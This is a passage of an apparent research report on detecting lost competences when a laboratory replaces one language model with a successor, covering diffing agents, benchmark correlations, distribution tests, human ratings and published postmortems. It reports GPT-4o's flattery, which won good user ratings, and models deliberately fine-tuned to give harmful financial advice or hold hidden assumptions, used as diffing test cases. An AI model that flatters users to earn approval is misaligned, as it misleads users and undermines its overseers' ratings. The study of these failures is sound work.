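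Google DeepMind blames the altered model rather than the agent. Training had changed much more than the model's assumption about gender, and some of the side effects were more noticeable than the intended change. In support of this, a reader commented on the post that the training examples were short and plain, so the model presumably learned to write that way too. This is a good defence if the question is whether the agent reports true differences, but it doesn't help a laboratory that wants to know whether a particular competence survived. A real successor also differs from its predecessor in many noticeable ways, and if each run stops at the first confirmed difference, the noticeable ones will use up most of the 50 runs.

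The instructions add to the problem because the agent had to avoid differences that apply to only a few prompts, and the loss of one narrow competence is such a difference. Avoiding such differences makes sense if the aim is to describe how two models generally differ. The laboratory also cannot calculate coverage for such an agent, because each prompt depends on earlier answers and there is no fixed *q* to put in the formula. If the agent reports nothing, the laboratory can only read the prompts the agent tried and judge whether any would have needed the competence.

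### Aiming probes at a change

Unlike people who compare models, programmers who compare two versions of a program know which lines changed and can record whether a test ran them. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses this information to check repairs to security flaws. A faulty repair may stop the program from crashing by making it reject every input, and the project's own tests may still pass. DeepDiff runs the original and repaired programs on inputs that didn't crash the original, and compares the values that the affected function writes.

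The test set contained 251 faulty repairs and 134 correct ones. Sarker and Lahiri kept this method of comparison and changed how they produced the inputs:

| How they produced the inputs | Faulty repairs caught | Correct repairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| By altering the input that caused the crash | 10% | 6% |
| A language model wrote them after seeing the flaw and the code around it | 46% | 16% |
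| A language model first suggested how this repair might change behaviour, then wrote inputs to show it | 64% | 18% |
| As in the row above, but trying the inputs written for one repair on others as well | 71% | 30% |

The same comparison caught seven times as many faults with better inputs. A laboratory using the weakest inputs would have passed nine in ten faulty repairs, with no sign of the problem in its results. Sarker and Lahiri therefore call a repair that passes "plausible" only with respect to the inputs they examined. They made the faulty repairs by introducing small errors into correct ones, so the percentages may differ for mistakes that programmers or AI systems make unprompted.

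False alarms also rose, and Sarker and Lahiri traced only 29% of them to weaknesses in their analysis. Developers sometimes deliberately change how a program handles harmless inputs, and inputs that reach more of the code reveal more of these changes. The same will happen with models, because B is supposed to differ from A. Probes that reach further will also produce more differences for somebody to examine and dismiss.

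Even in ordinary software, reaching the changed lines can take deliberate effort, because they may be reachable only through other parts of the program. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) traces calls backwards from a changed function to functions a user can call directly, then gives this information to a language model, which writes tests. After each round, it tells the model which changed lines the tests haven't yet run. On 463 proposed changes to Python projects, the tests ran an average of 90.7% of the changed code and exposed a difference in behaviour for 78.2% of the changes. Some of the other changes may not have affected behaviour at all.

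No such list exists for two language models. Further training can alter weights throughout the network, and a model trained from scratch shares none with its predecessor, so there are no changed lines for a probe to run. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* tries to make a rare change easier to see by exaggerating the difference between the two models. This could help with unwanted behaviours that appear in few answers, which is what Goodfire designed it for, but it still needs a prompt on which the difference has some effect.

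The laboratory has some clues about what to probe. It may know which data it left out of B's training, and which abilities A acquired in early stages that later stages could have weakened. Its engineers know which jobs they gave A because they expected it to do well. The laboratory could also start the diffing agents from fifty of A's logged tasks instead of seeds about haiku and eggs. Each run would then begin close to the work that matters, and the agent could vary the details to produce cases that the logs don't contain. The agent would need new instructions that tell it to report narrow failures and to continue after the first finding. DeepDiff's jump from 10% to 46% came from letting a model see the flaw and the surrounding code. That is some reason to expect a gain here too, though logs show where A was useful rather than what changed in B.

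## Whether tested abilities can stand in for untested ones

However well the laboratory chooses its probes, they will miss some of A's competences. The laboratory may still have reason to trust B with those, because a model that does well on one kind of task usually does well on others. If B matches A on everything the laboratory tested, it probably comes close to A on much of the rest. How close depends on how strongly abilities correlate and on whether B descends from A.

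### One number behind many scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

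Psychologists use the term "general factor" for a sum like the first one, to which every test contributes positively. The idea goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

The main components also predicted scores on tasks that were not used to calculate them. Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to fit a formula relating the components to success at agent tasks, which take many steps. The formula closely predicted GPT-4's performance.

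The pattern is weaker in newer data. In a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI of benchmarks created since 2023, the first component captured only about half of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a second component, barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". A laboratory that replaced a Claude model with another company's model of equal general ability might therefore lose an ability that the general score doesn't show.

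Two projects from 2026 predict individual scores. In one of them, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the model-benchmark pairs missing. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the data. The best method used two factors and had a median error of 4.6 points. They then predicted scores for 27 models using only data from models released earlier, plus five of each new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, though this figure counts the five known scores as perfect predictions.

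When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on one benchmark from scores on others, hiding the rest of its category caused no significant loss of accuracy. This suggests that a laboratory can learn about one kind of ability by testing others, and it is the best evidence here for inferring that an untested ability is preserved when tests find no loss. But accuracy did fall when they hid the benchmarks whose scores most closely followed those of the predicted benchmark, whatever their topic. Nobody knows whether any of the tests follows an untested ability that closely.

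Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, needed even less testing. They had 65 models answer 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and used 55 of the models to estimate how difficult each question was and which abilities it required. For each remaining model, their method chose 16 questions one at a time, based on the model's earlier answers, then predicted its scores on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted. The average error was below 7 points, and it fell below 6 with 128 questions. More questions help only a little because some of what makes a model good at a task is specific to that task. Chance also adds to the error, since each true score came from 128 questions, which alone could produce an average error of up to about 3.5 points.

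Errors of 4 to 7 points allow a rough estimate of a model's ability, but they are as large as the margins a laboratory might set for B. More seriously, the 112 tasks were new only to the model under test. The other 55 models had already attempted them, and the method used their results to estimate what each task required. No model has a score on an unlisted competence, so the laboratory can't learn how such a competence relates to the tests and can only assume that it behaves like a typical benchmark.

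### What equal general scores leave open

Epoch AI publishes correlations between its general index and individual benchmarks. They range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. The index is calculated from these same benchmarks, which inflates the correlations.

Suppose an unlisted competence correlates 0.9 with the general factor, and both are measured in units of their standard deviation across models, called the spread below. A model's level on the competence is then 0.9 times its general score plus a residual, the part the general score can't predict. The residual has a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

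If A and B have the same general score, their difference on the competence equals the difference between their residuals. For two unrelated models, the residual variances add up to 0.38, so this difference has a standard deviation of √0.38, or about 0.62 times the spread. For two models picked at random, the standard deviation would be 1.41 times the spread, so equal general scores remove more than half of the uncertainty. But if the spread is 20 points, the remaining standard deviation is still about 12 points.

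A model that descends from another probably shares many of its peculiar strengths and weaknesses. If *r* is the competence's correlation with the general factor and *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' residuals, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(2(1 − *r*²)(1 − *ρ*))

With *r* at 0.9 and *ρ* at 0.8, this comes to 0.28 of the spread, or 5.5 points in the example. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of Epoch AI's range. Its last two columns assume that the differences are normally distributed.

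| Correlation with general factor | Difference, unrelated models | Difference, residuals correlated 0.8 | Chance B is worse by half the spread or more, unrelated | Same chance, residuals correlated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.26 | 0.56 | 35% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 21% | 3.5% |
| 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 10% | 0.2% |

Much of the support for inferring that an untested ability is preserved comes from shared descent. A descendant is a slightly safer choice for a competence that correlates only 0.46 with the general factor than an unrelated model is for one that correlates 0.9. An unrelated model would need a correlation of 0.98 to match the descendant's 0.28.

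Descent matters even more because engineers came to depend on A for work it was unusually good at, while the calculation treats B as equally likely to be better or worse than A. Suppose A is 10 points better at diagnosing failed runs than its general score would predict. The laboratory should expect an unrelated model with the same general score to be 10 points worse than A, since there is no reason to think it shares A's advantage. A descendant whose residuals correlate 0.8 with A's should keep about 8 of the 10 points.

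The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, though some evidence suggests that models inherit their peculiarities. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,934 public models and recorded which ones developers had made by fine-tuning or merging others. Adding this information to a prediction method raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7–10 percentage points. This supports the assumption when B was trained further from A's weights, but it doesn't establish the size of the correlation. If B was trained from scratch, it may share far less with A.

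Zeng and Papailiopoulos seem to have found the opposite, because hiding all other models from the same company didn't significantly reduce accuracy. But on one of their two error measures, the p-value was 0.011, just above their threshold of 0.01. As Altman and Bland warned about medical trials, a nonsignificant result is poor evidence that there is no effect. Models from the same company may also be only distantly related.

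Even a true correlation of 0.8 could hide occasional severe losses. Suppose four in five successors inherit A's residual exactly, while in the fifth, training replaces it with an unrelated one. The correlation across all successors is still 0.8, but the chance that B is worse by a full spread is about 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 7,000 under a normal distribution. This pattern may be closer to accidental loss, in which training usually leaves a competence alone but sometimes ruins it.

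### Levels and losses

The correlations also depend on which models researchers include. New models are better than old ones at almost everything, so a sample that covers many years makes abilities look closely related. For example, one benchmark in Epoch AI's data includes models ranging from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025.

Krakauer tried to separate out this effect by dividing models into periods. Across four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. Only four models in the later period had complete scores, so the fall is only suggestive. Krakauer also found a correlation of just 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge.

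A and B are usually close in age, so the laboratory needs to know how strongly abilities correlate among similar models. Suppose general scores and the competence have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, but the standard deviation of general scores among recent models is only a quarter as large. If the residuals are unchanged, the correlation among recent models is 0.46. Two recent models picked at random would typically differ on the competence by 0.69 of its standard deviation across all models, and two with equal general scores would typically differ by 0.62. Once the laboratory knows that both models are recent, matching general scores add very little evidence that the models also match on the competence.

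A deeper objection is that these correlations describe the levels that different models have reached, whereas a loss is a change within one line of models. Psychologists face the same problem when they apply findings about groups to individuals. The group and individual patterns agree for height and weight, since taller people tend to be heavier and a child gets heavier while growing taller. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* explains that the patterns can differ when two abilities depend on the same resource. People with more of it may be better at both abilities, even if each person has to take from one to improve the other.

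Patterns across people sometimes differ from patterns within a person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) reported this for mental abilities in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes another example, from work by Fisher and colleagues. People who felt more fear also avoided things more, but the link within individuals varied from person to person, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

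Language models could behave similarly. A company with more computing power and better data can make a model that is better at both programming and writing. But if it then trains that model heavily on programming, the model's writing may get worse, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Programming and writing ability would then be positively correlated across models but negatively correlated across updates to one model.

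This objection weakens the argument from the general factor more than the argument from descent, since a B trained from A's weights still starts with A's abilities. With scores for many pairs of predecessors and successors, the laboratory could also check whether successors that drop on one benchmark tend to drop on others. If they do, the absence of losses on the tests is some evidence about untested abilities. If changes on different benchmarks are unrelated, even a strong general factor across models provides little reassurance about losses.

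### Abilities that benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks aren't a random sample of abilities, because each one needs answers that someone can grade and people who think it worth running. Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with 316 benchmarks and had 133 left after merging near-duplicates and dropping those with too few results. The obscure tests they dropped may resemble untested abilities more than the popular ones do. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which could make scores rise together even if the abilities are mostly unrelated.

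Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

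The distinction matters for unlisted competences because developers can't deliberately work on an ability that nobody has named. In a contingent world, B's developers would have no reason to preserve such an ability, but A's developers didn't deliberately create it either. It may have come from broad training, in which case B would probably have it too if its training was similar. It may also have come from particular documents, such as old engineering logs, that B's developers left out.

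Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they haven't seen in training and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when nobody outside the company knows its training data. A laboratory with private records is better placed, because it could turn some of A's stranger jobs into tests, run them on a range of models, and see how well ordinary benchmarks predict the results. This would still miss competences that nobody can recognise in the records.

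### Patients who pass the tests

Neurologists have seen people lose an important ability while their test scores stay high. In 1985, Eslinger and Damasio described EVR, an accountant whose surgeons had removed parts of both his frontal lobes. According to *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, his IQ was still above 130 and he scored well on tests of planning and mental control, yet he could no longer do his job properly or organise his life, and even fairly simple tasks took him hours. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes an architect with frontal damage who scored average or better on a wide range of tests but had to retire because he could no longer produce designs.

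Standard tests have clear rules that everyday life often lacks, so they may miss these problems. In 1991, Shallice and Burgess reported on three patients with frontal damage who did well on conventional tests. They gave the patients two new tasks that required them to organise their own behaviour and prioritise among competing demands. According to *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*, all three had marked difficulty.

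Later work compared such deficits with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which psychologists often use to measure the general factor. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* summarises studies in which lower fluid intelligence fully explained frontal patients' poor results on some classical tests. It didn't explain their difficulties with multitasking or understanding other people's thoughts, so in the terms used for A and B, those losses were in the residual.

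The link between EVR before and after his operation was at least as direct as the link between any AI model and its successor. His case shows that neither a high general score nor shared descent rules out a serious loss. It can't show how often such losses happen, because doctors write about patients like EVR when something has gone badly wrong. Surgery and head injuries also damage particular parts of the brain, whereas further training can change weights throughout a network. The pattern of loss varies even between human diseases. In the same paper's sample, patients with multiple sclerosis, which can damage many parts of the nervous system, did worse than healthy people on every test except multitasking.

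Shallice and Burgess could detect the problem once they stopped telling patients exactly what to do. Similarly, the laboratory could supplement the fifty separate failed runs with a morning's worth of partly described problems, giving B too little computing time to investigate them all and no instructions about which to tackle first.

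## What comparisons of outputs catch and miss

The sensitivity, *d*, is the chance of noticing that B's answer is worse than A's when a probe exercises a competence that B has lost. It depends on how much of each answer the comparison keeps. A benchmark reduces an answer to a score, whereas a statistical test may keep every word but ignore whether the answer is true.

### Scored benchmarks

A benchmark can detect any loss that turns enough right answers into wrong ones, but it misses a drop in quality among answers that still count as right. If model A names the cause of a failed run and explains how to confirm it, and model B names the same cause but gives a muddled explanation, both answers are scored as right.

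An average score can also hide a large loss in one skill. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) studied quantised models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. When they compressed the 35-billion-parameter Command R model to 4 bits per weight, its scores in languages other than English fell by an average of 2.8% across six measures. But its mathematics score fell by 13.1%, while one measure of whether it answers in the right language rose by 1.0%.

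Reading each score separately solves that problem, but the questions are still unlike much real work. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that these tests typically use the answer a model produces by always choosing its most likely next word, while users often get answers drawn at random from the many it could give. Most tests also ask for short answers, but people use models to write programs and hold conversations. A successor could get worse at keeping a long piece of work consistent and still score as well on multiple-choice questions.

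### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

Gao and colleagues do without marking and test whether two models' answers come from the same distribution. They designed the test for customers who rent a model from a hosting company and suspect that the company has altered it. It works like this:

1. Choose some prompts and collect several answers to each from both models.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
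3. Average this count over pairs of answers from A, over pairs from B, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. Add the two same-model averages and subtract twice the mixed average. If the models behave identically, the result should be close to zero.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two models many times, recalculating each time. Reject the hypothesis that the models are the same if the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

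If two answers from A agree at 12 positions on average, two from B also agree at 12, and mixed pairs agree at 10, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10, or 4. The shuffles show whether chance could easily produce a 4.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantised copies and copies with a hidden watermark 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected a copy that used 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers much less often. It detected further training more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercially hosted copies of Meta's Llama models, it flagged 11.

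Researchers have since found more sensitive tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports higher power, including when only some of the answers come from a substituted model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to the first token of its reply. They made 290 altered copies of five models, many with tiny changes, and measured how often each method scored an altered copy higher than the original compared with itself. The rate was 91.5% for their method, 87.8% for a set of 100 algebra questions, and 67.0% for the test from Gao and colleagues. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with their method and $332 with the algebra questions.

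However, a reply to the letter "x" can't demonstrate any skill. The method works because further training and compression usually affect all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its probabilities everywhere. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the hypothesis that the model's parameters are the same at two times. A laboratory replacing A with B already knows that this is false, so it learns nothing when the test rejects it.

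The size of the difference isn't a good measure of loss either. Gao and colleagues found that it accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming benchmark (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models had very different outputs even though both scored below 10%, because they failed in different ways. For example, one wrote faulty code while the other wrote nonsense.

Finding no difference would be more useful than finding one, because two models whose answers have the same distribution must be equally accurate on those prompts. But a small sample can miss a real difference, and a comparison that counts matching positions can measure zero difference between some distributions that differ. A successor model will almost never show no difference, so the test is better suited to changes that shouldn't affect the model's answers, such as a move to new servers.

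A benchmark is a special case of this test in which step 2 compares only whether the answers pass an automatic check, so it can detect only a difference in accuracy. The laboratory can choose how much of each answer to compare. Harmless changes in phrasing count as differences if it compares every word, but a comparison of marks alone misses anything the marking scheme leaves out. For an unlisted competence, nobody knows which parts of the answer to compare.

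### Human ratings

Human raters can respond to qualities that aren't in a marking scheme, which makes their ratings attractive for assessing unlisted competences. A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one.

In 2023, some developers claimed that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained several such models and had about 70 crowd workers compare the answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, the results were very different:

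| Size of model | Before imitation | After training on varied ChatGPT conversations | After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on varied conversations made both models worse at facts but made their answers look like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the imitation 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues think that crowd workers without expertise or much time can easily miss such errors. Judging with GPT-4 gave the same pattern of results.

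They had also removed prompts about programming because crowd workers couldn't judge the answers reliably. Crowd workers would have the same problem judging diagnoses of failed training runs. The laboratory's own engineers would be better raters, but even they might prefer a plausible wrong diagnosis until they learned what had caused the failure.

Training on another model's answers can work. In these results, training on similar factual questions raised both scores. Developers now use distillation routinely, so the pessimism about imitation has held up less well than the warning about raters.

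Human raters can also notice losses that automatic scores mostly miss. Marchisio and colleagues asked native speakers to compare the 103-billion-parameter Command R+ with a 4-bit version of itself. They used 150 hard prompts and 150 easier ones in each language:

| Language | Change in automatic scores | Human ratings, hard prompts | Human ratings, easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.3% | −16.6% | −9.4% |
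| Japanese | −1.7% | −16.0% | +2.6% |
| Spanish | −0.5% | −4.6% | −1.4% |
| Korean (no mathematics score) | −0.6% | −4.6% | −8.0% |

The human and automatic figures are on different scales. A human rating of −16% means that the compressed model won 42% of the comparisons instead of the 50% expected from an equally good model, not that it lost 16% of an ability. With 150 prompts and no ties, the standard error on this scale is about 8 points, so the French and Japanese results are only about two standard errors below zero and could partly reflect chance. But raters preferred the original on the hard prompts in all four languages, and the average of −10.5% is harder to attribute to chance. The raters probably noticed a loss on hard prompts that the automatic scores understated, though its size is uncertain.

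Using automated judges instead of the native speakers would cost less, but the automated judges disagreed with each other. On the hard Japanese prompts, the compressed model scored −15.3% with GPT-4 as the judge, close to the human figure, and exactly zero with a reward model, which predicts human preferences.

*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) only partly followed this up. It compressed Llama 3.3 70B, using English text to decide which weights mattered most, and found that this didn't disproportionately lower the model's automatic scores in other languages. But it used no human raters, and it acknowledges that a loss of naturalness is hard to measure without native speakers. Its result is therefore compatible with the human ratings from 2024.

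### Language models that describe differences

A preference doesn't tell the laboratory what has changed. Kempf and colleagues' main method produces descriptions in four steps:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both models' answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
2. A program removes the models' names, turns each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar notes.
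3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and attributes the hypothesis to whichever model most of the notes named. It discards the group if less than 65% of the notes agree.

Their other method feeds A's and B's answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses a sparse autoencoder to separate Llama's internal activity into features. Features that are active more often for one model's answers become hypotheses about how A and B differ. This is still a comparison of outputs, because the internal activity is Llama's, not A's or B's.

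To evaluate the hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues collected answers to 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini, decided which answer showed the described behaviour more strongly, or whether neither did. They used five metrics:

- **Frequency** is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears.
- **Accuracy** is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis names the right model.
- **Acceptance rate** is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the original prompts.
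- **Interestingness** is a rating from 1 to 5 of how much the difference would matter to a researcher or user.
- **Abstraction level** is a rating from 1 for details such as punctuation to 5 for general patterns such as a way of reasoning.

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one number, which can hide whether a difference is rare but reliable or common but weakly informative. A difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears on every prompt but points to the right model only 55% of the time. The loss of a narrow skill would resemble the first kind but would probably be rarer.

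The two methods scored about the same on frequency, accuracy and interestingness, but the main one produced more abstract hypotheses. Both detected that a version of the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The main method's clearest hypothesis about this had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). On the two versions of Gemini, the main method averaged only 63% accuracy and the other 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Differences between real releases were therefore harder to describe reliably than the effects of deliberate training.

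The main method also produced hypotheses that the specially trained Qwen and Gemma models each invented facts more often than their originals. This is close to a lost competence, and the method detected it without anyone asking about factual accuracy. But the two hypotheses were only 71% and 72% accurate, and the behaviour appeared on 39% and 27% of prompts. The loss of a competence that only one task in a hundred needs would show in far fewer outputs.

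The method can miss a loss of competence in several ways. It collects one answer per prompt, so it can't distinguish an occasional failure from a complete loss. It cuts answers off at 1,024 tokens, which excludes long work. If the loss shows on only two or three of the 1,000 prompts, there may be too few notes to form a group. If B improves on some tasks of the same kind and gets worse on others, the notes may fall short of 65% agreement. A loss may also get a low interestingness rating, because the criteria favor something more surprising than one model being "better or worse at X", though effects on capability also count in a finding's favor.

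A more serious weakness is that the model writing the notes has to recognise the better answer. If B's diagnoses are fluent but wrong, Gemini would need some of A's skill to notice the errors. The judge can't correct this, because its instructions forbid outside knowledge and tell it to ignore factual correctness unless the hypothesis is about correctness. Google DeepMind's diffing agents choose their own prompts, but they too have to recognise a worse answer.

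A comparison can still miss a difference when the prompts look relevant. When Kempf and colleagues rechecked the Gemma model trained to assume that users are female, they collected 200 answers from it and 200 from the original model to each of the 57 most suitable prompts. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the models didn't differ significantly. A larger set of 513 prompts gave the same result. Yet the trained model did make the assumption when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. The judge was also inconsistent. It marked one answer containing the words "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not another with nearly identical wording.

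The five metrics evaluate only the hypotheses that a method produces. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics can't show whether the method missed real differences. A method could score well on all five and still miss every lost competence.

### When developers' tests found nothing

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of problems that their tests missed. The two Anthropic cases involved changes around the model rather than a new model, and OpenAI's involved a change of behaviour rather than a lost skill. They are therefore evidence about how tests fail, but provide little evidence about how often successor models lose abilities.

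Three faults affected Claude in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes excluded the most likely next token. Whether this happened could depend on unrelated operations, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

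Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and engineers checked examples by hand and tried the changes on a small group. At the initial rate, a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two from the wrong servers, so even a test for any difference would have had trouble detecting one. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. Anthropic could check such evaluations only after finding the faults, because checking them requires a system known to be broken.

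In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing missed a 3% drop, which staff found when they removed lines from the instructions one at a time. The drop appeared in one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and with enough evaluations one score may drop by chance, but a drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation.

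A separate fault in Claude Code was harder to reproduce. From March 26, if a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program discarded Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn from then on, instead of only once. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change that caused the fault had passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An evaluation made of short, uninterrupted tasks would never trigger such a fault, however many tasks it included.

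Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines in them. More of its staff will use the same version as the public. It will give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial period and release them gradually.

Some of OpenAI's human testers were concerned about a change in GPT-4o's tone and style, but none explicitly identified it as flattery during the hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The trial with a small number of users was also unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured success with the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the training signals. A model trained to earn good ratings should score well in such a trial,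 even if it earns them through flattery.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called letting the automated evaluations and the trial overrule the testers the biggest mistake. With hindsight he is right, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, nobody can work out how much weight testers' doubts should get. The company has since committed to blocking launches because of such doubts even when the metrics are good, and it is adding evaluations for flattery and, for some updates, an optional early trial. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already promised to let more users test models before release.

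### Complaints from users

Users' complaints were important in all three cases, partly because users try far more tasks than any evaluation covers. In 2025, Anthropic did not realise that the token-selection fault probably affected Claude Opus 3 until users reported problems with that model. It also says that specific, reproducible examples from users allowed it to find the faults of 2026.

But people also complain when nothing has changed. They may have moved on to harder tasks, had a run of bad luck, or heard that the model has got worse and started noticing ordinary mistakes. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in both 2025 and 2026. Complaints began in early August 2025, but the company didn't open an investigation until late that month. Reports also contradicted one another, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have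 later requests sent there too, while other users saw no problem. Anthropic doesn't say how many complaints came from people unaffected by any of the faults.

A small fault can be hard to detect from complaints. Suppose that 2% of sessions lead to a complaint when nothing is wrong, and that a new fault affects 0.8% of sessions and makes half of those users complain. The overall complaint rate rises to about 2.4%. A laboratory with 1,000 sessions a month would receive about 24 complaints instead of 20, which is within the usual variation. A company with 100,000 sessions a month would receive about 2,400 instead of 2,000, which is far more than chance would produce if the normal rate is steady enough to compare with.

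Users are even less likely to complain about the loss of an unlisted competence, because they have to know that A would have done better. If B suggests the wrong cause for a failed run, the engineers may decide that the run was unusually difficult. The laboratory can check a complaint by giving A and B the same task several times each, provided it keeps A available after the switch. If A fails as often as B, the complaint was probably a false alarm.

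### Losses that nobody discovered

Staff or users eventually discovered all the faults in these accounts. Even with Anthropic's millions of users, it took about two weeks to fix the fault that discarded Claude's reasoning and a month to begin fixing the one that misdirected requests. If B loses a narrow competence that a few engineers need twice a year, they may never notice, and then no one will write an account of the loss.

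Published cases can't show how often tests miss a loss, because they leave out losses that nobody discovered and over-represent problems that enough users complained about. They also leave out the many releases where tests correctly found no loss, since companies have no reason to publish a postmortem when a release goes well.

Some evidence suggests that changes to hosted models often go unannounced. When Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 hosted models in 2024, only two of the nine companies hosting them had disclosed modifications that alter a model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 36 likely changes among the 147 run by six of the companies. These are changes in answers, though, and some may have been harmless.

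A laboratory with two fairly independent ways of finding losses could estimate how many both have missed, using the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose tests find ten losses, users find eight, and four are on both lists. Users have then found 40% of the losses that tests found. If they have also found 40% of all losses, their eight imply a total of about 20. The two lists together contain 14, so about six remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because losses that are hard to find with tests are often hard for users to notice too.

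## What comparisons of internal representations catch and miss

Comparing outputs can reveal a loss only if it shows in the answers. Looking inside the two models might avoid this limit. If A uses an internal pattern to connect a jump in the error with an earlier change of data, and B has no such pattern, a researcher might notice the gap without having thought of a test for it. Such comparisons do find differences that nobody was looking for, but most of the evidence is about behaviours that training added, with little about abilities it removed.

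### A single similarity score

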